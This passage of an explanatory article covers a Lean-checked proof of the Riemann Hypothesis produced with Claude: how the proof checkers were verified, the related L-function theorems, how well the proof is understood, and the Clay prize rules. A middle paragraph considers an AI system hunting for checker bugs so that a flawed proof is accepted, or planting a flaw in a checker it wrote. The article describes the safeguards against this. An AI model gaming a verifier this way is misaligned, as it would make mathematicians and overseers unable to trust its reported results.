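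Developers had also repaired the known faults, including the two behind the false Collatz proof. In August, several checkers accepted the false proof with the missing induction hypothesis. None of the 36 on the test site accepts it now, although a few can't process it. In late November, nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Con-leche and con-ron each rejected 94 and declined to give a verdict on the other three.

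Finally, the exported proof can't run code. If it could, one malicious program might corrupt every checker, and their agreement would no longer be evidence that the proof is valid. All the checkers read the same exported file, so a bug in the export program could affect them all. But the comparison tools look for Mathlib's statement in that file, and the kernels check the proof in it. If the file contains a valid proof of the right statement, errors in copying anything else don't matter.

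Con-leche also protects better against an AI system that searches the checkers for bugs. Testing shows that a checker rejects the bad proofs somebody thought of, but con-leche's consistency proof covers all bad proofs. To get one accepted, the system would need to exploit a flaw in the compiler or in something else the consistency proof assumes.

Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof that con-leche checked, which is a little uncomfortable. If Claude had left a flaw in the checker, it might later have exploited it. But the official kernel had checked con-leche's consistency proof, and con-leche was already part of Lean in mid-October, a month before Alpöge's breakthrough. Nanoda is also older than this work and has a different author. Breitner says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

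### The claims about other functions

Alpöge's other four theorems are about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. One example is

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …,

which helps to describe how many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and how many leave 3. The Generalised Riemann Hypothesis for these functions says that their nontrivial zeros also have a real part of 1/2.

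These theorems passed the same checks for axioms and matching statements as the main one. But according to IBTimes Australia, the communities' joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis. Anyone who wants to use the other theorems should first read their formal statements or consult an expert who has read them.

Mathematicians also use the name "Generalised Riemann Hypothesis" for much broader families of L-functions, which Alpöge's theorems don't cover. He expects the method to extend further with more time.

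### What people understand of the proof

Alpöge says he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. He published only the Lean code because, he said, a machine-written prose draft was unreadable and ran to more than 250,000 pages. IBTimes Australia reports that he later apologised for a joke about that figure, so the figure may not be reliable.

The idea he started from is easier to explain. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a similar statement for curves in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, and a root with multiplicity m counts m times. If you can build a polynomial of degree d that has a root of multiplicity m at each of N points, then mN ≤ d, so

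N ≤ d/m.

A high multiplicity therefore gives a tight limit on the number of points.

The obstacle is that whole numbers have no obvious version of multiplicity. Alpöge says the proof imitates it with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. He credits Claude with working out the chain's required length, about √X when the sum over primes runs up to X. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he took part of his description from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

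Others have started to explain the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a draft exposition within days. srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* reports that a group in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform, Aleph, to turn the Lean code into an article that covers the whole argument. Slijepčević says the article also gives the proof a much clearer logical structure.

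These accounts should make the proof easier to study, but Lean hasn't checked them, just as it hasn't checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Alpöge at least didn't suggest that a computer had checked his prose. He plans to write a proper account himself and expects mathematicians to simplify the argument greatly.

Another claimed proof came out on the same day, a manuscript of about 940 pages that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Experts were sceptical, and Masullo reportedly said it was far from ready. It has no Lean version, so people have to check it by reading it.

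### The Clay Mathematics Institute's position

On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a solution can win the $1 million prize only after it has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world have accepted it. An archive on a personal website probably doesn't qualify, and as of December no journal had published a full account of the proof. Even if a journal had published one that month, the institute couldn't have considered an award before December 2028.

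Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the announcement historic but said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize for a proof that relied so heavily on Claude.
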